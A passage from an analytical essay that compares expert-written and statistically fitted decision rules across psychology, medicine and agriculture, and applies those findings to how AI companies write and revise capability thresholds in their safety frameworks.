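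Karelaia and Hogarth found that judges tended to weight the cues better on tasks where they were more consistent, with a correlation of .42. The correlation is between task averages, so it may show only that some tasks are easier than others.

### Why the exact weights hardly matter

Goldberg modeled judges by fitting regressions to their verdicts. No company has asked its experts for verdicts on hundreds of AI models and then run a regression. Experts instead write capability thresholds based on what they think matters, which may differ from what drives their judgments. Goldberg's result would therefore have little bearing on written rules if the exact weights were important.

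Dawes discovered by accident that a formula does not need the experts' weights to do well. He had explained bootstrapping much as Goldberg did, as distilling the valid principles that experts follow imperfectly. Then he wondered whether the experts' weights contributed anything, and asked a research assistant to try formulas with random weights. For each set of data, the computer drew random weights for the cues 10,000 times, with only their direction fixed in advance, so that a higher test score, for example, always raised the predicted grade. In *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972), Dawes says of his earlier explanation, "I was wrong," and reports that the random formulas did better on the whole than the models of experts.

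Dawes and Corrigan published a fuller account in 1974, and Dawes reported the results again in 1979. The figures below are average validities. The last column shows how well weights fitted to outcomes did on new cases.

| Prediction | Judges | Models of judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| Grades, by Illinois students | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
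| Grades, by Oregon students | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Faculty ratings of Oregon students | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 |
| Value of ellipses in a laboratory | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 | – |

In the laboratory task, experimenters gave each ellipse a value that depended on its size, shape and greyness, and people learned to estimate the value by trial and error.

Equal weights predicted better than the judges and their models on all five tasks. They also predicted better than fitted weights on three of the four tasks that have both figures, because the samples were small. Dawes estimates that a researcher needs at least 15 or 20 cases per cue before fitted weights predict new cases better than equal ones. An organisation with few or no cases therefore loses little accuracy by using equal weights.

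Weights matter so little because different sets of weights put cases in much the same order. If X and Y are uncorrelated cues, a formula that counts X double and one that counts Y double still produce totals that correlate .80. The correlation is higher if X and Y tend to rise and fall together, as school grades and aptitude scores do. Decision theorists call this a "flat maximum" because accuracy falls slowly as the weights move away from the best ones.

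### Random weights against hiring experts

Dawes's experiment did not show how much of the experts' error came from poor weights and how much came from inconsistency. *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency* (Yu and Kuncel, 2020) separated the two using records from an international consulting firm. Psychologists with doctorates had assessed 847 candidates for management jobs at two companies, rating each on seven qualities, such as leadership and communication, and then giving an overall rating. Supervisors later rated the candidates' job performance.

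Yu and Kuncel combined the seven ratings with random positive weights. They either used one set of weights for every candidate or drew a new set for each candidate, which imitates a judge with no settled policy. They ran each version 10,000 times on each of three samples.

| Validity for later job performance | Financial company, 231 candidates | Food retailer 1980–88, 195 candidates | Food retailer 1989–99, 421 candidates |
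|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' overall rating | .17 | .16 | .13 |
| Random weights, new for each candidate | .09 | .16 | .12 |
| Random weights, same for every candidate | .18 | .34 | .24 |
| Equal weights | .19 | .33 | .22 |
| Best possible weights for that sample | .25 | .40 | .30 |

Random weights that stayed the same for every candidate did better than the experts in 77% of the runs for the financial company and in every run for the food retailer. Changing the weights from candidate to candidate cut the average validity in half. At the food retailer, the experts did barely better than these changing weights, even though the experts may have had information beyond the seven ratings.

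The experts' seven ratings were still valuable, because the experts had observed the candidates and scored qualities related to job performance. They did badly at the last step, combining the scores.

The comparison probably overstates how inconsistent each expert was. Each sample pools ratings from 23 to 30 assessors, most of whom saw too few candidates for the researchers to study them separately. Some of the inconsistency may therefore come from differences between assessors, with one stricter or more impressed by confidence than another, rather than from variation in each person's own judgments. A company whose evaluation staff change from year to year would face both kinds of variation.

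### What someone still has to know

Dawes and Corrigan concluded that the trick is to "know what variables to look at and then know how to add". Adding is easy, but someone has to know which cues are related to the outcome and in which direction. That direction also has to stay the same whatever the values of the other cues. Yu and Kuncel made the same assumption when they allowed only positive weights.

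A rule can lose all its validity if its author gets the direction of some cues wrong. Suppose four cues each correlate .30 with an outcome and .20 with one another. Dawes gives a formula for the validity of an equally weighted total of m such cues, m·r/√(m + m(m − 1)ρ), where r is each cue's correlation with the outcome and ρ is the correlation between cues. The four cues together have a validity of .47, compared with .30 for each alone. If the author has one cue backwards, the total's validity falls to .30, the same as a single cue. With two cues backwards, it falls to zero. Poorly chosen weights can do less damage than this. In Dawes's data, random weights had validities between .04 and .13 lower than equal weights.

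Experts are often good at choosing and scoring the relevant features. In a 1972 study that Dawes describes, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer that was then often fatal. They scored several features of each biopsy and then rated the overall severity of the disease. The overall ratings had almost no relationship to how long the patients survived, but the feature scores did predict survival once a researcher combined them with a regression. The doctors had identified and scored useful features but could not combine them into an accurate overall judgment.

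Dawes thought the same approach would work where nobody can measure the outcome. Suppose a university wants to admit students who will have fulfilling careers. It cannot define a fulfilling career precisely, and would have to wait 20 years after graduation to observe one. But it knows that intelligence and past achievement probably help, so it can still add up measures of them.

The nearest real case he gives is a dispute over police bullets. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to switch to hollow-point ammunition, which they said would stop attackers more effectively. Civil liberties groups objected that it would cause worse injuries. Each side brought in ballistics experts to argue for a bullet. Two researchers, Hammond and Adelman, instead asked the policymakers which qualities mattered, and asked the ballistics experts only to rate each bullet on those qualities, which were stopping power,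 the risk of serious injury, and the risk to bystanders. Since nobody could agree on the weights, Hammond and Adelman weighted the qualities equally. The top-scoring bullet had more stopping power than the one in use and was less likely to injure people, and all the parties accepted it.

An AI company could write this kind of rule, but the bullet problem was easier. Everyone knew that stopping power was good and injury bad, since those were the aims. The ballistics experts could also use physics to estimate how a bullet would behave. A biology test is further from the harm that an AI company worries about, and the link between them is the uncertain part.

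### Scoring the rules took outcome data

Every result in this section comes from a task with known outcomes. Goldberg needed the patients' diagnoses to test whether the models outperformed the psychologists, and Yu and Kuncel needed the supervisors' ratings. Karelaia and Hogarth left out studies that had no outcome data, because Re, G and C can't be calculated without it.

Goldberg recognised that he had proposed his method only for situations without outcome data but had to test it in one that had them. He thought it reasonable to assume that the same result would hold without such data. This seems right for inconsistency, because a tired expert is unlikely to become more reliable when there are no outcomes to check the judgments against.

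This is weaker evidence that experts know the right cues and directions. Dawes fixed the directions in advance, but earlier student records had already linked many of his cues, like Sarbin's, to success. In fields where researchers can run these tests, experts have also had some chance to discover which signs matter. Experts may choose cues and directions just as well in fields without outcome data, but none of these studies could show it.

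Dawes answered a related objection, that formulas might do worse than experts at predicting important outcomes far in the future. He pointed out that the distant future is harder for everyone to predict, so the objection holds only if formulas lose accuracy faster than experts do. Nobody had given him a reason to expect this, and critics had had 25 years to find an example. This is a good reply to someone who wants to keep using experts' unaided judgment, but it does not show that either method would be accurate enough to rely on.

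### What a threshold would need

To get these benefits, a company would have to write a rule like those in the studies, with several cues. A threshold that describes a single ability, such as being able to "significantly help" a novice make a weapon, still depends on several cues in practice, because staff infer that ability from many test results. They combine the results in their heads, which is the step at which experts performed worst. The company could instead name its tests in advance, put the scores on a common scale and add them up. In a small example from Dawes, the rate of lovemaking minus the rate of arguments among 27 couples correlated .40 with how happy they said they were, although neither rate was a significant predictor alone.

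One cue can be enough if it is the right one. In the bankruptcy study, the ratio of a firm's assets to its liabilities classified 80% of the firms correctly, more than the loan officers or their models did. But identifying that ratio as the one to use required knowing which firms had gone bankrupt. An AI company without comparable outcome data is safer relying on several tests than on one.

Knowing the direction of each cue is probably the easiest requirement for AI companies to meet. A model that gets better at troubleshooting laboratory work is unlikely to become less useful to a weapon maker. One complication is that a model that refuses to answer a test's questions will get a low score without being any less able. The greater danger is a test that has the right direction but little to do with the harm. Adding up the scores from ten such tests would give a perfectly consistent total that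 was nearly worthless, because Re would be close to zero.

The company would also have to apply the rule mechanically. If staff can reinterpret the results for each new model, Rs stays below 1 and the advantage over unaided judgment shrinks or disappears.

Even a rule that met all these conditions would gain only part of the benefit, because the researchers measured success with correlations. Critics objected that correlations ignore the costs of different mistakes. Dawes replied that most decisions involve choosing the best from a group, such as the top applicants for a fixed number of places, and that a correlation is a good measure of how well a rule ranks people. An AI company, however, usually has one new model and has to decide whether it needs stronger safeguards. Adding up test scores could give the company good reason to think the new model is more dangerous than the last one, but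 the total that should trigger the safeguards would still be a guess.

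## Written and fitted rules tested on the same cases

Most of the comparisons so far are between a rule and a person. A company that has already chosen to use a rule, but has no outcome data to fit one to, needs to know how much less accurate an expert-written rule is than a fitted one. A few researchers have measured this by testing both kinds of rule on the same cases, mostly in medicine, where patients are plentiful and the correct diagnosis usually becomes known fairly soon.

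### One program, two sets of numbers

In the early 1970s, Tim de Dombal and colleagues at the General Infirmary in Leeds built a program to diagnose sudden abdominal pain. Doctors recorded each patient's history and examination findings on a standard form, and the program estimated the probability of each of seven common causes.

The program used Bayes' rule, which requires the frequency of each disease among patients who arrive with the complaint and the frequency of each finding in each disease. In an invented example, half the patients have appendicitis and half have harmless pain, and tenderness low on the right side occurs in 80% of the first group and 20% of the second. Of 100 patients, 40 with appendicitis and 10 with harmless pain are tender, so a tender patient has an 80% chance of appendicitis. For each further finding, the program multiplies by that finding's frequency in each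 disease.

The Leeds team's program used frequencies counted in a survey of real patients. In *Computer-aided Diagnosis of Acute Abdominal Pain* (1972), de Dombal, Leaper and colleagues found that the program correctly diagnosed 91.8% of 304 new patients, compared with 79.6% for the most senior clinician to see each patient.

Surveys like this take a long time, and Hasman recalls in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain* that several researchers wanted to skip them and ask clinicians to estimate the frequencies. Leaper, de Dombal and two colleagues tried this on 472 patients, changing only the frequencies in the program. According to *Computer-Aided Medical Diagnosis*, a review of 58 such systems by Rogers, Ryack and Moeller (1979), the program was right 91.1% of the time with frequencies from patient records and 82.2% with the clinicians' estimates, so using estimates doubled the error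 rate.

The clinicians had a lot of experience with abdominal pain. It is so common that the 304 patients in the first trial reached one surgical unit in less than a year, and surgeons usually learn the true cause when they operate. But the two trials had different patients, so they don't show whether the program would still have beaten senior doctors when it ran on estimates.

Rogers and colleagues describe two similar tests. Birk and colleagues got 84% accuracy using numbers from medical records and less than 70% using physicians' estimates. Replacing Bayes' rule with a simple weighted sum of symptoms changed the accuracy by only 4 percentage points, less than a third of the difference between the two sources. Gustafson and colleagues, however, found that estimates did as well as recorded frequencies and took less time and money to collect.

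### Which estimates go wrong

Leaper's team compared only the final diagnoses, so its results don't show which estimates were at fault. A later study of babies with heart defects checked the estimates one by one. Three heart specialists at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London considered 27 diseases and 24 questions that a doctor might ask about a newborn. For each disease, they agreed on a range for how often each answer would occur, making 999 judgments in all. Spiegelhalter, Franklin and Bull (2013), in *Assessment, criticism and improvement of imprecise subjective probabilities*, then compared the judgments with records of the next 200 babies and found that their quality varied.

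| Disease | Finding | Specialists' estimate | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypoplastic left heart | Heart failure is the main problem | 90–95% | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Hypoplastic left heart | Baby is grunting | 30–40% | 7 of 19 (37%) |
| Aortic stenosis | Heart failure is the main problem | 90–95% | 2 of 4 (50%) |
| Non-urgent heart disease | A murmur without symptoms is the main problem | 100% | 11 of 21 (52%) |
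| Non-urgent heart disease | Heart failure is the main problem | 0% | 5 of 21 (24%) |

The estimates were good overall. The specialists gave 297 events a probability between 41% and 50%, and 131 of them (44%) happened. Their main fault was overconfidence. They gave 3,210 events a probability of zero, and 74 of those happened.

An error of about 2% matters when the estimate is zero, because Bayes' rule multiplies probabilities and a single zero makes the whole product zero. The specialists judged that a baby with aortic stenosis would never have cyanosis, a blue tinge to the skin, as its main problem, but one of the four babies with aortic stenosis did. A program using the specialists' estimates would have ruled out the correct diagnosis for that baby, whatever the answers to the other questions. Spiegelhalter and colleagues suggest reading every estimate of zero as a range from 0% to 4%.

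Some of the overconfidence may come from how the team collected its data, because the specialists had in mind what a doctor would see at their own hospital, while the records contained what referring doctors said over the telephone. Spiegelhalter and colleagues also suggest that their specialists did better than the Leeds clinicians because doctors had studied the presentation of these heart defects more carefully than that of abdominal pain. This is plausible, but the two studies measured different things. Nobody ran a diagnostic program on the heart specialists' numbers, and such a program might also have been several points less accurate than one using counted frequencies.

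### What experts say and what they do

The widest gap between written and fitted rules comes from plant disease. PLANT/ds, a program from the University of Illinois, diagnosed 17 soybean diseases from 41 facts that a grower could report without a microscope. It had two sets of rules. Computer scientists wrote one set from plant pathologists' descriptions of how they recognised each disease. A learning program derived the other from a few hundred cases that pathologists had diagnosed. In *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois*, Michalski, Davis and colleagues tested both sets on 340 cases.

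| | Rules from experts' descriptions | Rules learned from diagnosed cases |
|---|---|---|
| Correct disease listed first | 71.8% | 97.6% |
| Correct disease somewhere on the list | 96.9% | 100% |
| No diagnosis | 2.1% | 0% |
| Average number of diseases listed | 2.90 | 2.64 |

The pathologists' rules nearly always had the right disease on the list, so the pathologists evidently knew which signs went with which disease. Their rules were much worse at choosing between the listed diseases. The rules gave 80% of the weight to signs that the pathologists considered significant and 20% to signs that merely confirmed the diagnosis. In one worked example, a plant in August has mildew on the upper surface of its leaves, where powdery mildew grows. The powdery mildew rule scores 0.90. The downy mildew rule scores 0.79, even though downy mildew grows on the lower surface, because the rule averages seven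 significant conditions and the side of the leaf is only one of them. The program lists every disease within 0.2 of the top score, so the grower gets both names.

The learning program had only the pathologists' diagnoses to learn from, with no laboratory results, so it built a rule from experts' verdicts, much as Goldberg did with his psychologists. Goldberg's models gained only a little accuracy because he compared them with the psychologists' own verdicts. Here the learned rules were compared with the experts' descriptions of how they reached their verdicts, and those descriptions left out a good deal.

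Capability thresholds are also experts' descriptions, so they may leave out just as much.

The results of the original soybean experiment, which Michalski and Chilausky published in 1980, need some caution. Around 1990 Marion Edwards tried to reproduce them but could not get the published results for the written rules, even the simple ones. In *Soybean data explanation*, Bloedorn (1992) passed on notes to the keepers of a public archive. The notes show that the archived data differed from the data the experimenters had used.

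Edwards also found what looks like a mistake in one of the written rules by comparing it with cases. The rule for rhizoctonia root rot required below-normal rainfall, but all ten cases in the archive had above-normal rainfall. In a second file, which Michalski supplied, only one case in 17 had below-normal rainfall. Either the pathologists had the direction of this cue backwards or someone copied the rule incorrectly.

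### A near-tie on hospital wards

Nurses regularly measure hospital patients' pulse, blood pressure, breathing and other vital signs. An early warning score gives each measurement 0 to 3 points, depending on how worrying it is, and adds them up. If the total reaches a cut-off, staff call for help. In 2012, a group at the Royal College of Physicians in London introduced the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which uses seven measurements.

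Badriyah, Briggs and colleagues, in *Decision-tree early warning score (DTEWS)*, used 198,755 sets of measurements from 35,585 emergency admissions to test whether a computer would choose the same points as the expert-written score. For each vital sign, their software divided the readings into ranges with different death rates over the next 24 hours. A range got no points if its death rate was below the average of about 1%, 1 point if it was up to twice the average, 2 if it was up to three times the average, and 3 if it was higher.

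The team then compared the two scores by AUROC, the chance that a patient who is about to have the event scores higher than one who isn't. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Event within 24 hours | NEWS | Learned score |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiac arrest | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| Unplanned move to intensive care | 0.857 | 0.862 |
| Death | 0.894 | 0.899 |
| Any of the three | 0.873 | 0.877 |

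The two scores perform almost equally well, though NEWS did slightly better on cardiac arrests. With either score, staff who responded to the highest quarter of readings would catch about 83% of the patients who were about to die. The cut-off would be 4 points on NEWS and 5 on the learned score.

The clinicians who wrote NEWS made only minor changes to an earlier score, ViEWS. Its designers had adjusted its ranges by trial and error to predict death within 24 hours, using the same hospital's records that Badriyah and colleagues later used. ViEWS is therefore a fitted rule, although its designers fitted it by hand. The near-tie shows that patient people with a large database can match an algorithm, but it is little evidence of how good the score would have been if its designers had not had data on deaths.

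Both scores were also tested on the records that had shaped them, which gave them an advantage. Several team members had financial ties to the company that sold the software for recording the measurements, although this gave them no obvious reason to prefer one score to the other.

NEWS did less well against a fitted score in a different group of patients, those recovering from heart surgery. *Logistic early warning scores to predict death* reports an AUROC of 0.778 for a score fitted to such patients and 0.754 for NEWS. When the cut-offs were set so that each score raised the alarm on 9% of readings, the fitted score caught 43% of the readings that came within 24 hours of an event, and NEWS caught 40%.

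### What separates the near-ties from the losses

The tests use different measures of accuracy, so the gaps between written and fitted rules are hard to compare across tests. Still, some differences between the rules probably help explain why the results vary so much.

| Test | Experts' rule | Fitted rule | What the experts supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain, Leeds | 82.2% correct | 91.1% correct | Frequency of each finding in each disease |
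| Birk and colleagues | Under 70% correct | 84% correct | Estimates of the same general kind |
| Gustafson and colleagues | About equal | About equal | Probabilities |
| Soybean disease | 71.8% correct | 97.6% correct | Descriptions of how they diagnose |
| Vital signs, general admissions | AUROC 0.873 | AUROC 0.877 | Points, after tuning on deaths |
| Vital signs, heart surgery | AUROC 0.754 | AUROC 0.778 | The same points, for new patients |

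The experts behind NEWS had the most help from outcome data, and their rule came closest to the fitted one. The Leeds clinicians had probably seen thousands of outcomes over their careers, but they had to estimate frequencies from memory. Meehl's critics often appealed to clinical experience, but the Leeds test suggests that experience is a poor substitute for counting outcomes, even when clinicians only supply the frequencies and a program combines them.

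How much experts must specify may also matter. The designers of NEWS had to settle a few ranges for each of seven measurements, while the heart specialists had to make 999 judgments, any of which could be badly wrong. A mistake in a points system like NEWS also does limited damage, because each measurement adds only 0 to 3 points. In Bayes' rule, one probability mistakenly set to zero can outweigh all the other evidence. This is a reason to prefer points to probabilities when experts write the rule, and it fits Dawes's finding that crude weights do little harm. But the probabilities stated by Gustafson's experts did as well as the recorded frequencies, so asking experts for probabilities does not always produce a worse rule.

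Well-understood causes probably help experts write good rules. Doctors know why a failing heart or a lack of oxygen changes the pulse and breathing, and which direction is dangerous. But the heart specialists also understood their subject, and were still badly wrong about how non-urgent disease presents. It is impossible to say how much each of these differences contributed, because there are so few tests and nearly every difference favoured NEWS.

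Capability thresholds have few of these advantages, although a threshold does contain far fewer judgments than a table of 999 probabilities.

### How fitted rules fail

The software that built the learned ward score would have wrongly given no points to dangerously cold patients, those with a temperature below 32.1°C, because none of them died within 24 hours. Patients only a little below normal received 2 or 3 points. Badriyah and colleagues changed the score to give the coldest patients 3 points. The learned score also differed from NEWS on very slow breathing and very high blood pressure, and they thought the most likely reason was that few patients had such readings.

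A fitted rule is therefore least reliable where cases are rare, and an expert who knows that extreme cold is dangerous can do better there. This is some reason for optimism about written thresholds, since the harms that worry AI companies are all rare. But the example favours expert judgment, because the researchers had reliable knowledge from the rest of medicine and could see from the neighbouring ranges that the zero made no sense.

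Fitted rules can also lose their calibration when they are used in a new place. A rule is well calibrated if events it gives an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time. In the invented example, the program gave tender patients an 80% chance of appendicitis because half of all patients had it. Suppose family doctors refer far more people with mild pain to another hospital, so that only 20 in 100 patients there have appendicitis. Sixteen of those 20 are tender, and so are 16 of the other 80. The true chance for a tender patient is now 50%, but the program will keep reporting 80% until someone updates it with the new hospital's counts.

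The Leeds program ran into this problem when other hospitals adopted it. According to Hasman, differences in referral policy could change how common each disease was, and doctors elsewhere used the same terms with different meanings. The Leeds team had already dropped findings that their own doctors interpreted differently from one another, but this did not address differences between hospitals. Hasman warns that the program could become dangerous in these circumstances, and reports that it first needed a lot of extra work, including training for the clinicians. In a later trial with 16,737 patients in British hospitals, diagnostic accuracy rose from 45% to 65% when hospitals used the program. Attempts to extend it to more conditions, such as gynaecological disorders, did not succeed.

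NEWS also performed poorly on new patients. *Early warning scores for predicting in-hospital mortality* tested it on people with an acute aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery, and found an AUROC of 0.581 for death in hospital. At the best cut-off, NEWS flagged 38% of the patients who died and 27% of those who lived. This task was harder than the one its designers had tuned it for, because a death in hospital may come many days after the measurements.

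The choice of outcome can affect a comparison as much as the choice of patients. In *Validation and performance of a geriatric early warning score (GEWS)*, a score for frail older patients had an AUROC of 0.796, compared with 0.732 for NEWS, when the researchers counted every kind of clinical event. When the researchers counted only life-threatening events, which NEWS was designed to predict, the scores did not differ significantly.

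Time seems to do less harm to a fitted score, at least over a few years. The heart surgery researchers repeated their comparison with a score fitted only to readings from before 2017. Its AUROC was 0.737, compared with 0.778 when they fitted it to a random two-thirds of all the readings. But the AUROC for NEWS, which they had not fitted, fell by nearly as much, from 0.754 to 0.717. Most of the drop therefore came from patients whose outcomes were harder to predict, and the fitted score kept most of its lead.

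### Turning a written rule into a fitted one

An organisation does not have to choose one kind of rule for ever. Spiegelhalter and colleagues describe a way to start with experts' estimates and let real cases gradually take over. They treat each estimate as if it summarised a number of cases that the experts had already seen. If the experts give a range with midpoint m and half-width h, that number is

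n = m(1 − m)/h²

The specialists thought that 30–40% of babies with hypoplastic left heart would be grunting. With a midpoint of 0.35 and a half-width of 0.05, that estimate is equivalent to a sample of 0.35 × 0.65/0.0025 = 91 cases, about 32 of them grunting. Over the following year, 19 more babies with the disease had a record of whether they were grunting, and 7 were. Adding them changes the estimate only slightly, to 39 out of 110, or 35.5%, because the specialists' estimate was already close to the observed rate.

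A wider range counts as fewer imaginary cases, so real cases change the estimate faster when experts admit that they are unsure. If the experts answer 0% or 100% to every part of a question, h is zero, n is infinite, and no number of babies will change the estimate. The specialists had done this for the main problem in non-urgent heart disease, where they were most wrong. Spiegelhalter and colleagues were experimenting with large finite values of n instead.

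The method depends on a steady supply of cases. Great Ormond Street received about 200 babies a year, and even that gave the specialists only four with aortic stenosis. Hospital wards supply outcomes much faster. Badriyah and colleagues used about two years of records, which include 3,149 sets of measurements taken within 24 hours of a death, a cardiac arrest or an unplanned move to intensive care. The team had already used the same records to compare NEWS with 33 other early warning scores, and NEWS did better than all of them. Clinicians could check their initial beliefs about pulse and breathing against thousands of outcomes within a few years. An AI company can revise the wording of its thresholds as often as it likes, but it has no such records for checking whether a revision was an improvement.

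## How capability thresholds are written and rewritten

Doctors who write a warning score can check it against records of which patients died. The people who write capability thresholds start from a scenario for how a disaster might happen. They have revised many of their thresholds within a year or two, and few of those revisions were responses to something that had gone wrong.

### From a scenario to a sentence

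OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives the fullest account of the process. Staff begin with a scenario, such as a terrorist attack with a known pathogen by people with a little scientific training. The scenario must involve severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be plausible, measurable, either immediate or impossible to remedy, and "net new". A harm is net new if nobody could have caused it at that scale, or at that cost, with the tools available in about 2021. OpenAI is therefore looking for dangers with almost no track record, which insurers would find hardest to price.

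Next, threshold writers ask what currently stops people from causing the harm. In Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), staff trace the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and define a threshold as the smallest set of abilities a model would need to cause it. Anthropic's threshold for new chemical and biological weapons explicitly assumes that a shortage of specialists is currently the main barrier. The threshold's usefulness depends on whether this factual claim about weapons programmes is correct. If production equipment were the harder obstacle, a model could replace every specialist without making an attack much more likely.

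Threshold writers then turn the obstacle into a description of what a model can do. In OpenAI's biology scenario, a model reaches the High threshold if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in making a known weapon. "Counterfactual" means beyond what those novices could manage with unlimited access to the tools of 2021.

The sentence defining a capability threshold contains no test score, so staff choose evaluations to judge whether a model has reached it. Specialists wrote OpenAI's biology tests, which cover five stages of making a weapon, from the initial idea to the release, and include questions about troubleshooting laboratory procedures. Each automated test has an "indicative threshold", a score the company picks in advance as a sign that the model may have reached the capability threshold. Slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies and probing by human experts,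 check the automated results. Google also sets "alert thresholds" below its capability thresholds, to warn staff that a model may cross one before they next assess it.

The last step is to attach safeguards. At the High level, OpenAI wants strong protection against theft during development and against misuse before release. The top level, Critical, is for models that create a new kind of threat, and OpenAI calls for safeguards on these even during development. It had not worked out what those safeguards should be when it wrote the framework, and it promised to halt further development of any such model until it had.

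### Three companies' wording

Google also has two kinds of threshold. Its critical levels mark abilities that could lead to severe harm, and in April 2026 it added lower "tracked" levels for significant but not severe harm. The table condenses all three companies' wording for the dangers they have most in common.

| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
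| Known biological weapons | Can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make and use weapons with potential for catastrophic damage | High: gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in making known threats | Tracked: helps people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of significant harm. Critical: the help adds expected harm "at severe scale" |
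| New biological weapons | Can stand in for a world-leading specialist, so that a well-funded team could develop and use a new weapon | Critical: lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a known or new one without human help | No separate level |
| Cyberattacks | None | High: removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a broad goal | Critical: helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale |
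| Automated AI research | Could replace all the company's researchers and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, or doubles the rate of AI progress | High: equals giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: a superhuman research agent, or a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Critical: has substantially accelerated AI progress, or can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost |

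The companies address similar dangers but compare their models with different baselines. OpenAI considers how much a model adds to the tools of 2021, and Google considers how much it adds to a world without generative AI. For new weapons, Anthropic compares its models with the best AI of 2023. A fixed baseline prevents a company from arguing that its model adds little because everyone already has a chatbot nearly as good. But OpenAI and Google accept similar reasoning when they decide on safeguards. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a comparable model with weaker protection, as long as it says so publicly, does not meaningfully raise the overall risk and stays more protective than the rival. Google may consider the abilities of other companies' public models when it judges whether its own adds much risk.

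The companies also cover different dangers. Google has an exploratory threshold for models that could manipulate people's beliefs on a large scale. OpenAI tracked persuasion until April 2025, and Anthropic has no such threshold. Google's thresholds cover nuclear and radiological weapons as well as biological ones. OpenAI studies nuclear and radiological weapons but has no threshold for them, and Anthropic's current thresholds don't mention them.

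### Which words someone can measure

Some of the wording refers to things a researcher could count or time, but most of the thresholds also contain a word that somebody has to interpret.

| Wording | What someone could measure | What someone has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| "significantly help" (Anthropic) | How often people with undergraduate science training succeed at a task with and without the model | How large a difference is significant, and whether the task resembles making a weapon |
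| "many hardened real-world critical systems" (OpenAI) | How many working attacks the model finds in a chosen set of systems | Which systems are hardened and critical, and how many is "many" |
| Expected harm "at severe scale" (Google) | Very little directly | How likely an attack is, and how much worse the model makes it |
| A fifth of the time it took in 2024 (OpenAI) | The number of weeks between two models | Whether the two models are a full generation apart |
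| "double the rate of progress" (Anthropic) | Growth in computing power and in the efficiency of algorithms | What counts as progress overall, and how much of it AI caused |

Most of the precise figures describe people and baselines. Anthropic explains in footnotes that a "well-resourced" team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, that there are perhaps hundreds of world-leading specialists, and that a catastrophic weapon is one that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. These details help a reader picture the scenario, but they don't set the actual cut-off, which is how much help is too much.

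Anthropic's test for automated AI research is the most quantitative of the thresholds. It requires progress in AI to be at least twice as fast as the company would have expected, and also twice the fastest rate it observed over at least three model generations before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, caused much of the doubling, so that further acceleration seems likely.

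In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, which together are equivalent to a 9-fold increase in scale. Two normal years bring an 81-fold increase (9 × 9), so doubling the rate of progress means an 81-fold increase in one year, not an 18-fold one. A 40-fold increase in one year would be only about 1.7 times the normal rate (log 40 ÷ log 9) and would fall short of doubling, even though it would feel extraordinary to the people working on it.

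OpenAI's Critical level for the same danger uses a higher number. Its example is progress that took about 20 weeks in 2024 taking only four, sustained for several months. But OpenAI does not specify how to tell whether AI caused the speed-up, and a superhuman research agent would also meet the threshold.

Even Anthropic's test requires judgment, both to measure progress and to estimate how fast research would have gone without AI. The company uses scale only as an illustration and has not fixed a unit for overall progress. No one can observe the pace of research without AI, and as AI takes over more of the work, the years that could serve as a comparison become more distant and less relevant.

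### The evidence behind the wording

None of the three companies gives a calculation or study to explain why it set its thresholds where it did. Anthropic, for example, does not say why progress has to double rather than grow by half or triple. The parole board in the invented example could at least see how many people it would wrongly keep in prison with a cutoff of 40% and with one of 50%.

The companies mostly describe whom they consulted and how they reasoned. OpenAI draws on its own research and on academics, independent specialists, industry bodies and the US government. Google explains its choice of how strongly to protect each kind of model from theft. It recommends only moderate security at its biological threshold because the people who would gain most from such a model are unlikely to be able to steal it. This seems sensible, but it rests on plausibility. Google admits that its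 assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis".

When Google's staff decide whether a model's safeguards are good enough, they may consider one kind of outcome data, which is how often people have tried to misuse such models and how serious the results were. This record could become quite informative over time. But Google uses it to adjust the safeguards, and its policy does not describe using it to test whether the threshold is in the right place.

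Outside reviewers have made similar criticisms. Anterola and colleagues compared the thresholds and found that companies had set them ad hoc and with little justification, which is consistent with the differences in baseline and scope described above. If evidence had determined the wording, companies with similar models would probably have written more similar thresholds.

Nobody has shown that the evaluations are valid in the sense the actuarial studies used. OpenAI wants tests with "high precision and high recall". Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of dangerous models that set off an alarm. To calculate either, a researcher needs a set of models known to be dangerous or safe from evidence other than their test scores. OpenAI's deep dives are the nearest substitute. They can show that an automated test agrees with a laboratory study or a panel of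 experts, but not that the test or the deep dive tracks the chance of an attack.

Companies have also had trouble running the tests properly. After its first year with a policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as prompting it to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. It judged the risk of a serious underestimate to be low, but such omissions make a model look less capable, and therefore safer, than it is.

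### Nine versions of one policy

AI companies expect to revise their safety policies, so the term "frozen expert judgment", meaning a decision that experts make once and everyone afterwards applies, does not fit written thresholds well. Google expects its framework to "evolve substantially". OpenAI and Anthropic each call theirs a living document, and Anthropic has changed its policy eight times since the first version.

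| Version | Date | Main change | Reason Anthropic gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | First version | – |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Adds a threshold for AI research, downgrades the one for models that can copy and sustain themselves, and drops tests fixed in advance | A year's experience with the tests |
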